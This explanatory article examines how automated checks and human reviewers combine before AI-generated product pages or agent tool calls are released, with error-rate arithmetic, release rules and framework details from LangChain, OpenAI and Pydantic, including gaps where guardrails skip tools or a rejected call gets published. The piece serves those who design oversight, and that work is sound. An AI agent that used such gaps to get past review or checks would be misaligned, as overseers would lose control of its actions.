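# Human review of AI-generated content: when a reviewer's approval should override an automated safety check

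## How AI-generated content is checked and reviewed before release

In human review of AI-generated content, a person approves, corrects or rejects what a generative model has written before the public sees it. Organisations usually combine this review with automated checks, each of which tests one property of the content, such as its length, whether it contains a banned claim, or whether it matches the document it came from. They need both once a model writes more than the staff can read. In 2024 Amazon launched a system that drafts product listings for the businesses selling on its site. Sellers accept nearly 80% of the drafts, according to *Going beyond AI assistants* (2025), a post from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. AWS says more than 900,000 sellers have used the system.

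Automated checks and human reviewers both make mistakes, and a check may block a page that a reviewer considers fine. Either a person or a rule in the software then has to determine which result counts. If the check always takes precedence, good pages stay unpublished and staff reword warnings to satisfy a word list, but if the reviewer always does, one hurried approval can release the error that the check was meant to stop.

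### One page, from generation to release

Suppose a shop uses a language model to write its product pages overnight from manufacturers' data sheets and the shop's price list. Each page is an item, meaning one generated record, and has five fields: a title, a description, a price, an image text (the words a screen reader speaks in place of the picture) and a safety warning. On the page for a fan heater, the description ends "quiet, and safe to leave on overnight", but the safety warning reads "It is not safe to leave this heater unattended". The page gives the price as £34.99, but the price list has £43.99.

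The checks then run, and one of them searches every field for the phrase "safe to leave", which the shop's lawyers have banned. It finds the phrase twice on the heater page. The system records a finding each time a check fails on one field of an item, so the page has two findings. The one on the description is correct, but the one on the warning is mistaken, because there the phrase follows the word "not". The price check only tests for a number with two decimals, so £34.99 passes. The phrase check is a gate, a check whose failure stops the content from going out, so the page stays unpublished until a person or an automated process deals with the findings.

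In Amazon's pipeline, as AWS describes it, one language-model step fills in more than 50 attributes of a listing and another validates them. The system then runs automated tests and regenerates listings that fail, and the seller accepts or edits the result. A listing goes live once it has passed the checks and the seller has accepted it, so the seller's acceptance doesn't replace the checks. Regenerating a listing takes little effort and is mostly sensible, but a listing rewritten until it passes may still contain errors the checks cannot detect, and passing makes it look more accurate than it is.

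Other systems pause until a person decides. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, documentation for developers who build agents (programs in which a model takes actions through software tools), distinguishes automatic guardrails from human approval. A sensitive action pauses the run, the application can store its state, and the run resumes after a decision, even if that takes hours. According to the same page, output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. In a page generator where one agent drafts the safety warning and another assembles the page, the draft gets no output check of its own, so an empty list of findings can mean either that every check passed or that some never ran.

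By morning, the heater page is waiting for human review, either because the automated safety check stopped it or because the shop sends all its pages, or a sample, to a reviewer.

### Why every kind of check makes both kinds of mistake

The phrase check is a fixed rule. Fixed rules, such as word lists, length limits and patterns for phone numbers, are fast and behave the same way every time. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon system for search advertisements with a rule against "sale", "discounts" and "clearance", because such words may give a misleading impression of the price. But a rule matches strings of letters regardless of their meaning, so a ban on those three words would allow "Half price this week" and block an ad for a car jack with generous ground clearance.

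A trained classifier replaces the list with a statistical model, fitted to examples that people have labelled good or bad. It gives each piece of content a score, and somebody sets the score at which content fails. AWS's security guidance page *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses* has customers set the sensitivity of content filters by category, alongside word lists and pattern matches. A classifier can catch a threat in words that no list contains. But it misses bad content unlike its examples and blocks harmless text that resembles the bad ones, so it may score a description of a boning knife as violence.

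Many teams use a second language model to judge properties that no one could write a rule for, such as whether an ad is too vague. They give it the page and written instructions, and it returns a verdict or a score. The accuracy of these judges varies widely. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested them on feedback about 366 faulty programs by high-school students and found that they were too lenient, recognising over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid. Liu and colleagues found the opposite with advertisements, where their judge was stricter than people. The two tasks have little in common, so neither result transfers to product pages, and a shop has to test its judge on its own content to learn whether it is too lenient or too strict.

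Getting the same verdict from an AI judge twice does not show that the verdict is correct. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges whose verdicts are almost perfectly repeatable but depend heavily on which of two answers comes first. More capable judges are less affected by order, but still affected. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7% from the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. An automated check that judges one page at a time avoids this order effect, but its verdicts can still be consistently wrong. Taking a majority vote among several judges did not reliably help either, because the judges made the same mistakes. In panels built from a single Qwen3 model, the estimated correlation of errors ranged from 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that the extra votes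 add nothing.

The remaining option is to compare the content with its source. Satyadharma, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2025), in *Auto prompting without training labels*, had language models compare the structured attributes of products in an e-commerce catalogue with the products' titles and descriptions. Their example of a true error is a jacket listed as "water-resistant", a term for light rain only, but described as keeping the wearer dry in heavy downpours. Their example of a false alarm is a wooden walking stick with "rubber" listed as its base material. Given a general prompt, the model rejected that value because the stick was wood. The value was correct because "base" meant the tip that touches the ground, and adding an instruction that explained this corrected the model's verdict.

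The test set held 1,577 wrong values and 12,148 right ones. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and instructions tailored to each attribute, the check caught 90% of the wrong values and wrongly failed about 1% of the right ones (calculated from the published precision). With a plain prompt, the same model caught 69% and wrongly failed nearly 5%. Newer models presumably do better, but this gap comes from the instructions alone. Language also mattered. With tailored instructions, a smaller model, Mixtral 8x7B, caught 53% of wrong values in the English set and 19% in a separate Spanish one.

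The definition also has a gap, because Satyadharma and colleagues count a value as correct if nothing in the source contradicts it. Describing the heater as "quiet" would therefore pass if the data sheet gives no noise level, and so would an error copied from the data sheet. Requiring explicit support would catch the unsupported claim, but it would also reject many reasonable inferences.

### Counting misses and false alarms

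Two rates describe how well a gate works: its sensitivity, the share of bad content it catches, and its false alarm rate, the share of good content it wrongly stops. The advertising study provides real counts for both, because human reviewers and the automated system judged the same 150,000 generated ads. The reviewers rejected 2.79% of them. The results below are scaled down to 10,000 ads.

| | Gate stopped the ad | Gate passed the ad | Total |
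|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers rejected the ad (bad) | 126 | 153 | 279 |
| Reviewers accepted the ad (good) | 890 | 8,831 | 9,721 |
| Total | 1,016 | 8,984 | 10,000 |

The gate caught 126 of the 279 ads that reviewers judged bad, a sensitivity of about 45%. It also flagged 890 of the 9,721 good ads, a false alarm rate of about 9%. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues instead report 89.57% agreement with the reviewers. High agreement is easy to achieve when nearly all the ads are good, and a gate that passed every ad would have agreed with the reviewers 97% of the time.

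Reviewers working the queue see the ads in the first column of the table, which are the ones the gate stopped. They had no objection to 890 of these 1,016 ads, or seven in eight. A stricter threshold raised sensitivity to about 65% and the false alarm rate to about 36%, so the gate would stop about 3,700 ads in 10,000 to catch 182 bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad ad does, and it might be for ads that lack a safety warning.

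These figures assume that the reviewers' verdicts were correct, which overstates the reviewers' accuracy. When the team re-examined a sample, 97% of the acceptances held up, but only 71% of the rejections did. At those rates, for every 10,000 ads, reviewers would have accepted about 290 bad ads and correctly rejected about 200. They would have caught only about 40% of the bad ads, though this estimate is rough because a small change in the 97% figure would change it a lot. On these numbers, a reviewer who disagrees with an automated check is not necessarily better at detecting bad ads.

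False alarms in individual fields also add up over a page. With a false alarm rate of just 1% per field, and assuming independent errors, about 40% of flawless listings with 50 attributes would get at least one finding ($1 - 0.99^{50}$). For the heater page, which has five fields, the figure is about 5%. It therefore matters a lot whether a finding holds back one field or the whole item.

Nor does the share of pages that pass tell a shop what share of its pages are good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works out the distortion. Write $\theta$ for the true share of good pages, $s$ for the gate's sensitivity and $f$ for its false alarm rate. Good pages pass at the rate $1-f$ and bad ones at the rate $1-s$, so the expected pass rate is

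$$(1-f)\,\theta + (1-s)(1-\theta).$$

With $s = 0.7$ and $f = 0.1$, the pass rate is $0.3 + 0.6\,\theta$. It is 60% on a night when only half the pages are good and 87% when 95% are good. The share of good pages, $\theta$, can be recovered by estimating $s$ and $f$ on a set of pages that people have labelled and then solving for $\theta$, but the result is only as reliable as the labels.

### What the reviewer sees

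Review screens differ in what they show beside the content. Akeneo sells software that retailers use to store product data, and its *Generating AI Attributes with PX Insights* lists what a reviewer should read before accepting an AI-written attribute: the text, a confidence score such as 9/10, and the reasoning. The score indicates how much verifiable evidence the AI found for the claim. The reasoning explains why the text is useful, for instance that it answers a question that keeps shoppers from buying, but doesn't show that the text is true. The reviewer can then reject the text and have the system generate another, or fill in the attribute and edit it afterward. The list doesn't include the source passage, so a reviewer who doubts the score has to find the source separately.

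Tools also differ in how much content each decision covers. In Akeneo, reviewers approve or reject single attribute values and can comment on the ones they reject. Optimizely's *Product approval* describes a competing tool in which reviewers click "Approve Product" or "Reject Product" for the whole product and can give a reason. Sitation's *How Do I Demo Plezio Draft in Akeneo?* describes an add-on in which the reviewer approves or ignores each piece of text, but nothing is published until every product has a decision and somebody clicks "Review & Publish".

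*Implementing Human-in-the-Loop AI Review in Drupal Content Moderation* (Khader, 2026) describes a review process for Drupal, a widely used open-source publishing system. An AI draft enters a state named "Needs review", where a model compares it with the site's written guidelines and returns a confidence score and suggestions. An editor then accepts, edits or rejects the draft. Khader, who works for a company that builds Drupal sites, claims that review workloads fall when teams turn rejections into new guidelines. This is a practitioner's impression, but it is plausible because correcting one page does not prevent the same fault on the next.

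The word "approved" in a system's records does not necessarily mean that a person reviewed the content. An AI extension for the shop software Mage-OS can either hold generated values as "pending" until an administrator approves them or auto-approve them and write them to the product at once. Drupal's *[Meta] AI Content Review Workflow*, a plan by the project's own AI initiative, proposes a state named "AI Approved", which could mean approval by either a model or an editor.

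In the shop, a reviewer has the heater page open, with two findings and an "Approve" button. The finding on the warning is false, but the one on the description is true. Should the reviewer's approval override the failed check? If the reviewer overrides the gate, that is, decides to release content that the gate has failed, because the warning is obviously fine, does the override cover only the warning, or also the description, or even tomorrow night's version of the page? And can the reviewer tell that £34.99 is wrong when the price list is in another system?

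## What a reviewer's decision does to a failed check

A reviewer who clicks "Approve" on the heater page may mean any of four things, and the shop's software should respond differently to each.

By approving content, a reviewer says only that it may go out as shown, and can do so without knowing that any check exists. An override releases content that a check has blocked. A correction changes the content, which leaves the check's finding attached to text that no longer exists. In a dismissal, the reviewer judges the finding to be a false alarm.

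A reviewer can override a check without dismissing its finding, and vice versa. The two are easy to confuse because a reviewer who dismisses a finding usually releases the field too. Suppose another gate limits titles to 80 characters, and the heater's title has 84 because the manufacturer's model number is long. A reviewer who releases the title anyway overrides a check that was right. On the same page, the reviewer can dismiss the mistaken finding on the warning and still hold the page because of the dangerous sentence in the description.

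A click on "Approve" can stand for any of these, depending on the gate's verdict and the reviewer's:

| Reviewer's verdict on the field | If the gate passed it, "Approve" means | If the gate failed it, "Approve" means |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong with it | Approval | Dismissal of the finding, then release |
| It has a fault but can go out | Approval despite a fault the gate missed | Override of a correct finding |
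| It had a fault, which the reviewer has fixed | Correction, not yet checked | Correction, not yet checked |
| None, because the reviewer didn't read it | Approval in name only | Accidental override |

After a dismissal, somebody should repair the phrase check, or the same false alarm will stop the kettle page tomorrow. If the reviewer overrides a correct finding, the check needs no repair, but the shop will want to know who accepted the fault and why. After a correction, the checks have to run again. If the log records only "approved", the shop can't tell which of these to do.

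More review options help only if they match the decisions reviewers are making. LangChain, a framework for building agents, offers four options for reviewing a tool call, which is the model's request to run a tool with particular arguments. In the shop, the tool would publish a page and the arguments would be the page's five fields. "Approve" runs the call as proposed, "edit" lets the reviewer change the arguments first, and "reject" refuses the call and returns feedback to the model. "Respond" returns the reviewer's own words as the tool's result, and is meant for tools designed to ask a person a question. The developer chooses which options to offer for each tool, so a tool that runs database commands might allow only approval and rejection.

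LangChain warns developers not to use "respond" for refusals, because the model receives the reply as a successful tool result. If a reviewer responds with "don't publish, the price is wrong", the tool doesn't run, but the agent may carry on as if the page were live. None of LangChain's four decisions lets a reviewer mark the check as wrong, so a shop that wants to record these dismissals has to add its own button for them.

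### Four rules of release

The damage from a reviewer's mistaken click depends on how much authority the software gives it. Under *gate alone*, the automated check (the gate) decides and nobody reviews the content. Under *both must pass*, a field is published only if it passes the gate and a reviewer approves it. Amazon's listing system follows the second rule, since a listing must pass the checks and the seller must accept it.

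Under *flagged items only*, reviewers see just the fields that the gate has stopped, and they can release them. The other fields go out unread. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a similar component for tool calls. Calls on an allowed or trusted list run immediately, and the rest wait for a person to approve or cancel them. Under *reviewer has the last word*, a person reads every field and treats the gate's findings as advice.

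There are $B$ bad fields and $G$ good ones. The gate has sensitivity $s_g$ and false alarm rate $f_g$, and the reviewer has sensitivity $s_r$ and false alarm rate $f_r$. We assume for now that their errors are independent, so the reviewer is equally likely to catch a bad field whether or not the gate caught it. Under the "both must pass" rule, a bad field is released only if the gate and the reviewer both miss it, which has probability $(1 - s_g)(1 - s_r)$. Under the "flagged items only" rule, a bad field is blocked only if the gate catches it and the reviewer agrees, which has probability $s_g s_r$.

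In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 fields, 2% are bad, so $B = 200$ and $G = 9{,}800$. The gate catches 90% of the bad fields, the reviewer catches 60%, and each wrongly stops 5% of the good ones.

| Rule | Bad fields released | Good fields blocked | Fields a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate alone | $B(1-s_g)$ = 20 | $G f_g$ = 490 | 0 |
| Both must pass | $B(1-s_g)(1-s_r)$ = 8 | $G[1-(1-f_g)(1-f_r)]$ ≈ 956 | 9,330 |
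| Flagged items only | $B(1-s_g s_r)$ = 92 | $G f_g f_r$ ≈ 25 | 670 |
| Reviewer has the last word | $B(1-s_r)$ = 80 | $G f_r$ = 490 | 10,000 |

The flagged-items rule releases the most bad content of the four, though it is probably the one most people would design by instinct, because people review only what a machine has flagged. The gate lets 20 bad fields through, and reviewers then release 72 of the 180 it caught. They also release about 466 good fields, between six and seven for every bad one they release.

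If the shop tunes its gate from a log that records only approvals, and counts every approval as a false alarm, the gate will start passing the errors that reviewers miss. Reviewers release about 538 of the 670 flagged fields, and 72 of those, more than one in eight, are real errors.

When a field must pass both the gate and the reviewer, reviewers read 9,330 fields to catch 12 bad ones that the gate missed, and they also block about 466 good ones. That seems excessive for product descriptions but might be reasonable for medicine labels. Giving the reviewer the last word looks even worse, because the shop pays for 10,000 readings, blocks as many good fields as the gate alone would, and releases four times as many bad ones.

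That last comparison depends heavily on the gate catching 90% of everything that can be wrong, which few gates do. The gate in Amazon's advertising study caught about 45% of the ads that reviewers judged bad. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, the gate alone releases 110 bad fields, requiring both to pass releases 44, and the flagged-items-only rule releases 146. Giving the reviewer the last word still releases 80, which is now fewer than the gate alone. Whatever the four rates are, requiring both to pass never releases more bad content than the other rules, and the flagged-items-only rule never releases less.

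### When the gate and the reviewer miss the same errors

The check's mistakes and the reviewer's are often not independent, though it is convenient to assume they are. The heater's wrong price, £34.99, got past the price check and will probably get past the reviewer too, because it is believable for a fan heater and neither the check nor the reviewer has the price list to compare it with.

Write $m$ for the share of bad fields that both miss. Under independence, $m$ is $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$. It can't be higher than 0.1, since the gate misses only 10% of bad fields. Both must pass releases $Bm$ bad fields. Flagged items only releases every bad field that at least one of the two misses, which comes to

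$$B\,[(1-s_g)+(1-s_r)-m].$$

In the worst case for shared misses, $m = 0.1$ and the reviewer overlooks every error that the gate overlooked. The "both must pass" rule then releases 20 bad fields instead of 8, as many as the gate alone, and the reviewers have read 9,330 fields without catching an error. The flagged-items rule does slightly better, releasing 80 bad fields instead of 92. The reviewer's overall sensitivity is still 60%, so more misses among the fields the gate passed mean fewer among those it stopped. The results for the gate alone and for a reviewer with the last word don't change, because only one verdict counts under those rules.

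False alarms can also overlap. If reviewers object to exactly the good fields that the gate wrongly blocks, the flagged-items rule releases none of them, and 490 good fields stay blocked instead of 25. This could nearly happen if the gate uses a lawyer's word list and the reviewers were trained on the same list.

The shop can't measure the overlap from its logs, because an error that both the gate and the reviewer miss produces no finding, rejection or disagreement. It has to sample fields that both passed and check them much more thoroughly than usual against the data sheet and the price list. Review is most useful when the reviewer has evidence that the gate lacks, so showing the price list entry beside the price would help more on the heater page than adding a second reviewer who sees the same screen.

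### Checks before review, and checks after it

A check that runs before review gives the reviewer information. Suppose a finding points to the problem sentence and so raises the reviewer's sensitivity on flagged fields from 0.6 to 0.9. The flagged-items rule then releases 38 bad fields instead of 92, and a reviewer whose decision is final releases 26 instead of 80. These figures are assumed, and the change may also block more good fields, because reviewers who rely on findings will uphold more of the mistaken ones. If the reviewer agrees with every finding, the flagged-items rule gives the same result as the gate alone, releasing 20 bad fields and blocking 490 good ones. The absence of a finding may also influence the reviewer, by making a field look safer than it is.

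A check that runs after review tests the final text, including anything the reviewer typed. Suppose the reviewer looks up the heater's price and enters "£4399" instead of "£43.99". The price check could not catch the model's error, but it catches this one because the decimals are missing. If the checks ran only before review, the heater would go on sale for £4,399.

Reviewers correct enough fields for new faults in their rewrites to matter. Under the flagged-items rule in the example, they object to about 133 fields, of which 108 are bad and 25 are fine. If they rewrite all of them and introduce a new fault in one rewrite out of twenty, they create about 7 bad fields that have not been checked. By comparison, the "both must pass" rule releases only 8 bad fields in total. Running the check again on the rewrites would leave fewer than one of the 7 if it catches 90% of bad fields.

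If the checks run only after review, reviewers spend time on fields that a word-list check would have sent back in a millisecond, and they learn of a finding after they thought they had finished. Automated checks usually take little computation, so the shop can run them before review and again after any edit.

After a reviewer edits a field, the software has to re-run every check on that field, not only the one that failed, and any check that compares it with another field. A reviewer who replaces "safe to leave on overnight" with a careful sentence about timers, for example, may exceed the length limit. But if the software re-runs every check on the page, the phrase check will fail the untouched warning again, even though the reviewer has just dismissed that failure as a false alarm. The software therefore needs to store each dismissal with the exact text and the check it concerned.

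An edit can pass the second run of the check and still be wrong. For example, "Safe to be left on overnight" contains no banned phrase but is as dangerous as the original.

LangChain checks edits more narrowly. In the mode where each tool call gets its own review request, it compares the edited arguments with a schema, which formally describes the arguments the tool takes and their types. If an edit leaves out a required field, LangChain saves nothing and names the field so that the reviewer can try again. It skips this comparison for tools whose arguments the developer supplied as a raw JSON schema, even though the reviewer's screen can show that schema. A schema can require the price to be a number, but not to match the price list, so the shop would still have to run its own checks on the edited page.

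LangChain recommends keeping edits to a tool's arguments small, because large changes may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and call the tool several times. LangChain also documents that when an application sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the valid answers can run while the screen still lists them as pending. A reviewer who answers them again runs those tools twice.

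### How agent frameworks combine checks and approvals

Developers who build an agent on a framework inherit its order of checks and approvals, often without having chosen it. Agno, another framework, separates the two. Its automatic checks mask personal data, screen for attempts to hijack the model and moderate content before the model receives the user's message. Agno's rationale is that such checks "shouldn't wait on a human". People later confirm or reject particular tool calls, such as one that issues a $500 refund.

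The order is harder to establish in OpenAI's tools. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the guide for its JavaScript kit, describes tool guardrails, automatic checks that run before and after a function tool executes. A guardrail that runs beforehand can reject the call and prevent the tool from running. According to the companion guide, *Human-in-the-loop*, the software determines just before the tool executes whether the call needs approval. Both steps come between the model's request and the tool's execution, but neither guide specifies which comes first. OpenAI's *人类在环*, a Chinese edition of the guide for the Python kit, places the approval step at the moment the model issues the call, which fits either order.

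If the guardrail runs first, reviewers see only calls that have passed it, and a rule change during a long wait for approval may go unnoticed. If approval comes first, reviewers will sometimes approve a call that the guardrail then rejects. In either order, a call seems to need both the reviewer's approval and a pass from the guardrail, because OpenAI runs tool guardrails on every call to a function tool and describes no way for an approval to switch them off. A team can find out which order its version uses by attaching a guardrail that always rejects to a tool that needs approval, then checking whether the approval request appears.

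According to OpenAI's *ガードレール*, a Japanese edition of the guardrail guide, tool guardrails don't check handoffs from one agent to another, tools that OpenAI hosts, or the built-in tools for running shell commands and editing files. A developer can require approval for a shell command, but no tool guardrail will test it, so the reviewer is the only one of these two safeguards that applies. Guardrails on the user's message run at the same time as the agent by default, so a tool may already have acted when one of these checks fails. Developers can make the agent wait for the checks, but this slows it somewhat.

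For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends that an automatic check first compare the proposed action with the written scope of the job and deny anything outside it. Only ambiguous or high-risk actions go to a person, and if the review times out, the action doesn't happen. Denied actions don't go to review, so a reviewer can't override the denial.

Long pauses create another problem, because the software may repeat a test when the agent resumes. LangChain lets developers attach a condition to a tool, so that a call waits for a reviewer only if the condition is true. LangChain evaluates the condition again after the reviewer answers. If it is now false, LangChain runs the tool and ignores the answer, even if it was a rejection.

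Suppose the shop pauses only pages with an open finding. At 2 a.m. the phrase check flags the heater page, and the agent pauses. At 8 the lawyers, tired of false alarms, remove "safe to leave" from the check's list. At 9 the reviewer rejects the page because of its price. The agent resumes, sees no open finding, and publishes the page despite the rejection.

LangChain tells developers that the condition must return the same result for the same call. It should therefore depend only on the call's arguments, not on the time of day, a word list that staff can edit, or a language-model judge whose verdict may vary. In LangChain's default mode, a reviewer answers a batch of calls together, and the software matches answers to calls by their position in the list. In this mode, the framework raises an error if the condition's result has changed for only some of the calls, but that doesn't help if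 it has changed for all of them.

In Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the documentation for a set of add-ons to a Python agent framework, a guard is a developer's check on a tool call. The guard runs first and can allow the call, block it, replace its arguments, ask the model to try again, or ask for a person's approval. If it asks for approval, the run ends with a list of pending requests, and the reviewer can approve, deny or change the arguments. The guard runs again when the agent resumes. Approval cancels only the request for approval, so the guard can still block the call on this second run.

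Pydantic and LangChain both repeat a test after the reviewer has answered. The repeat can stop a call the reviewer approved in Pydantic, and release a call the reviewer rejected in LangChain. Wrongly stopping an approved call is much safer than wrongly releasing a rejected one. Pydantic's guard presumably also tests a reviewer's edits, since it runs after other components have changed the arguments, but the documentation doesn't say so explicitly.

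The guard can still replace the arguments on the second run, so if it rewrites banned phrases, the shop could publish wording that the reviewer never saw. The message history would keep the model's original arguments, so anyone who investigated later would find text that differs from what was published. Pydantic's guards also don't check tools that the developer's own application executes. If the shop's existing software publishes the pages, that software has to run the final check.

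A reviewer's approval doesn't lift a block, so a Pydantic developer decides in advance whether a person can overrule each check. If the phrase check blocks, no reviewer can release the heater's warning without rewording it, even though the warning is good. If the check requires approval instead, the reviewer can release the warning, but can just as easily release "safe to leave on overnight".

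## When an approval should be allowed to bypass a check

The shop can't grant an override for just one sentence, such as the heater's blocked safety warning, even when the reviewer can see that the sentence is fine and releasing it seems obviously right. Once the override button is on the screen, reviewers will press it for hundreds of fields, some of them really bad.

The case for having the button rests on four premises:

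1. The gate stops good content as well as bad.
2. The reviewer has relevant information that the gate doesn't use.
3. Of the fields the gate stops, the reviewer releases good ones more readily than bad ones.
4. Releasing a bad field costs little enough compared with blocking a good one, or the shop can undo it in time.

Most people accept that automated checks make mistakes, but studies of real overrides give mixed support at best for the common assumption that a reviewer can tell a false alarm from a real error.

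### Why not repair the gate instead?

If an automated check wrongly blocks pages, fixing the check could free later pages as well as the current ones. Hospitals have learned this with prescribing software, which shows doctors an alert when an order looks dangerous and usually lets them override it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists alerts caused by design faults, including one that appears when a doctor starts checking a patient's medication list before the pharmacist has finished. Overriding that alert doesn't fix the fault. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) also warns that overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians overlook correct alerts.

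This is a good argument for repairing gates, but a weak one against overrides. A repair takes time, and the heater page is due this morning. Some false alarms would also remain after any reasonable repair. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) assesses separately whether a drug alert's content is correct and whether it is relevant to the patient. An alert can state a true rule about a drug and still not matter for that patient. Similarly, the check is correct that the heater's title is too long, but the title may still display properly.

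### Does the reviewer know more than the gate?

A reviewer's approval should override the check on the heater's warning, because the reviewer understands the word "not". It probably shouldn't override a check on the price. If the shop added a check that compared each price with the price list, a reviewer without the list would have no grounds for overruling it. The second premise can therefore hold for one check and fail for another on the same page, so the shop has to consider, for each check, what a reviewer could see that the software doesn't test.

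A reviewer with better information than the automated check may still not act on it, because the check's finding also makes some decisions more comfortable than others. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail decisions that judges made with and without an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright considers this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. Presumably a lenient decision is easier to defend afterwards if the official advice was lenient too. A reviewer can similarly defend leaving a page blocked by pointing to the flag, and so may leave it blocked even when they know it is fine.

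### The break-even rule

Write $L$ for the loss from releasing a bad field and $W$ for the cost of wrongly blocking a good one. Compare two policies, one that leaves every flagged field blocked and one that lets reviewers override. With the symbols used for the four release rules, overrides free $G f_g(1-f_r)$ good fields and release $B s_g(1-s_r)$ bad ones. They pay if the first number times $W$ exceeds the second times $L$, which rearranges to

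$$\frac{L}{W} \;<\; \frac{G f_g}{B s_g}\times\frac{1-f_r}{1-s_r}.$$

In the hypothetical batch of 10,000 fields, overrides release about 466 good fields and 72 bad ones. They are worthwhile only if a bad release does less than about 6.5 times as much harm as a wrong block.

The first factor on the right describes the gate, which stops 490 good fields and 180 bad ones, or 2.7 good fields for every bad one. The second describes the reviewer, who releases 95% of the good fields and 40% of the bad ones, a ratio of 2.4. If the reviewer decided by coin toss, both rates would be the same, so the second factor would be 1 and overrides would break even at 2.7.

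The sensitivity of 0.6 on flagged fields was an assumption. If it is instead 0.136, a value from research on why reviewers miss errors, the reviewer releases about 156 of the 180 bad fields. The break-even ratio then falls to 3.0, barely better than the coin's.

For a single field the rule takes a simpler form. If $p$ is the probability that the field is bad, releasing it pays when $pL < (1-p)W$, which means

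$$p < \frac{1}{1+L/W}.$$

At a cost ratio of 6.5, the limit is 13%. In the example, 72 of the 538 overridden fields are bad, which is also 13% because the example is at break-even. But that average can combine many fields with a 2% chance of being bad and a few with a 60% chance. The overrides may be worthwhile overall even if some are terrible decisions, and the shop would do better to find where those occur and remove the override button there.

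Improving the gate weakens the case for overriding it. If a repair cuts the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, the gate stops only 98 good fields along with the 180 bad ones, and the same reviewer breaks even at 1.3. By contrast, Amazon's advertising gate stopped 890 good ads for every 126 bad ones, and a reviewer with the assumed rates would break even there at about 17. An organization that repairs a gate should therefore reconsider who may override it, because the old permission was calculated for a less accurate gate.

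Reading also costs money. Under the flagged-items rule, reviewers read 670 fields. If each reading costs a tenth as much as a wrong block, the break-even ratio in the main example drops from 6.5 to about 5.5.

### What a wrong release and a wrong block really cost

The rule is only as good as the two costs in it, and people can easily misjudge both.

A reviewer can usually fix a wrong block in about a minute by rewording the field. For example, "Never leave this heater unattended" means the same as the blocked warning and contains no banned phrase. When rewording is that easy, $W$ is small and the case for an override is weaker. Rewording can be harder when a product's legal name contains the banned word or the manufacturer insists on exact wording. It also carries a risk, since a reviewer who rewords thirty warnings to satisfy a word-list check will sooner or later make one of them worse.

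The cost of a wrong release has a part that grows with time and a part that doesn't:

$$L = K + h\,t,$$

where $t$ is the number of hours until somebody withdraws the field, $h$ is the damage per hour, and $K$ is the damage that withdrawal can't reverse. Suppose a reviewer wrongly overrides the new price check and the heater goes on sale for £34.99 instead of £43.99. The shop loses £9 on each one. If twenty people buy before anyone notices, that comes to £180. If keeping the page offline for the morning would have cost £30 in profit, the ratio is 6, and the override right just about pays. If thirty people buy, the ratio is 9 and it doesn't. For "safe to leave on overnight", nearly all of the damage is in $K$, because taking the page down does nothing for a house that has already burned.

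The fourth premise is weakest here. "We can always take it down" is true only if somebody notices the problem, and the person best placed to notice has just decided that the field is fine. The shop can shorten $t$ by re-checking a sample of overridden fields the same day. It can't do much about $K$ except leave the override button off checks where $K$ is large.

In medicine, researchers have measured some of the harm that follows wrong overrides. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of drug alerts. In one of them, from intensive care, 16.5 adverse drug events (counting potential ones) followed every 100 wrongly overridden alerts, compared with 2.74 for every 100 that doctors were right to override. The events after appropriate overrides may have had nothing to do with the alerts.

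### Recruiters who overruled a hiring test

Researchers have tested the third premise, that people release the right things, more directly than the others, though mostly outside publishing. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst). The firms encouraged hiring managers to use the rating but let them overrule it. A manager made an exception by hiring one applicant while another with a better rating went unhired.

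Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see why a manager made any particular exception, so they compared managers who overruled the test more often with those who did so less. Across 445 managers, those who made more exceptions by one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points, on an average of about 20%) hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. If managers overruled the test only when they knew something it missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better hires, not worse ones. The firms care a great deal about how long workers stay, because half of those who left did so within 99 days, and the first weeks are paid training.

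The study rules out some innocent explanations better than others. The data don't record job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks like one who ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the result held. They also compared people hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants whom the same manager passed over and hired in a later month. The passed-over green applicants stayed 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired before them, a difference too small to be sure of. The gap was clearer for red applicants, as the yellow and green applicants passed over for them stayed 12% and 14% longer. Data from the firms that recorded output per hour showed no sign that people hired as exceptions made up for their shorter stays by working faster.

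This suggests that managers made many of the exceptions for reasons unrelated to how long the person would stay, though it doesn't prove that every exception was a mistake. The exceptions also removed much of the test's benefit. By the study's estimates, testing lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average rate of exceptions, but by only about 9% at one where the rate was a standard deviation higher.

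### Bail judges who overruled a risk score

The results for bail judges are worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so in about 12% of the cases where it recommended release and over half of those where it recommended detention.

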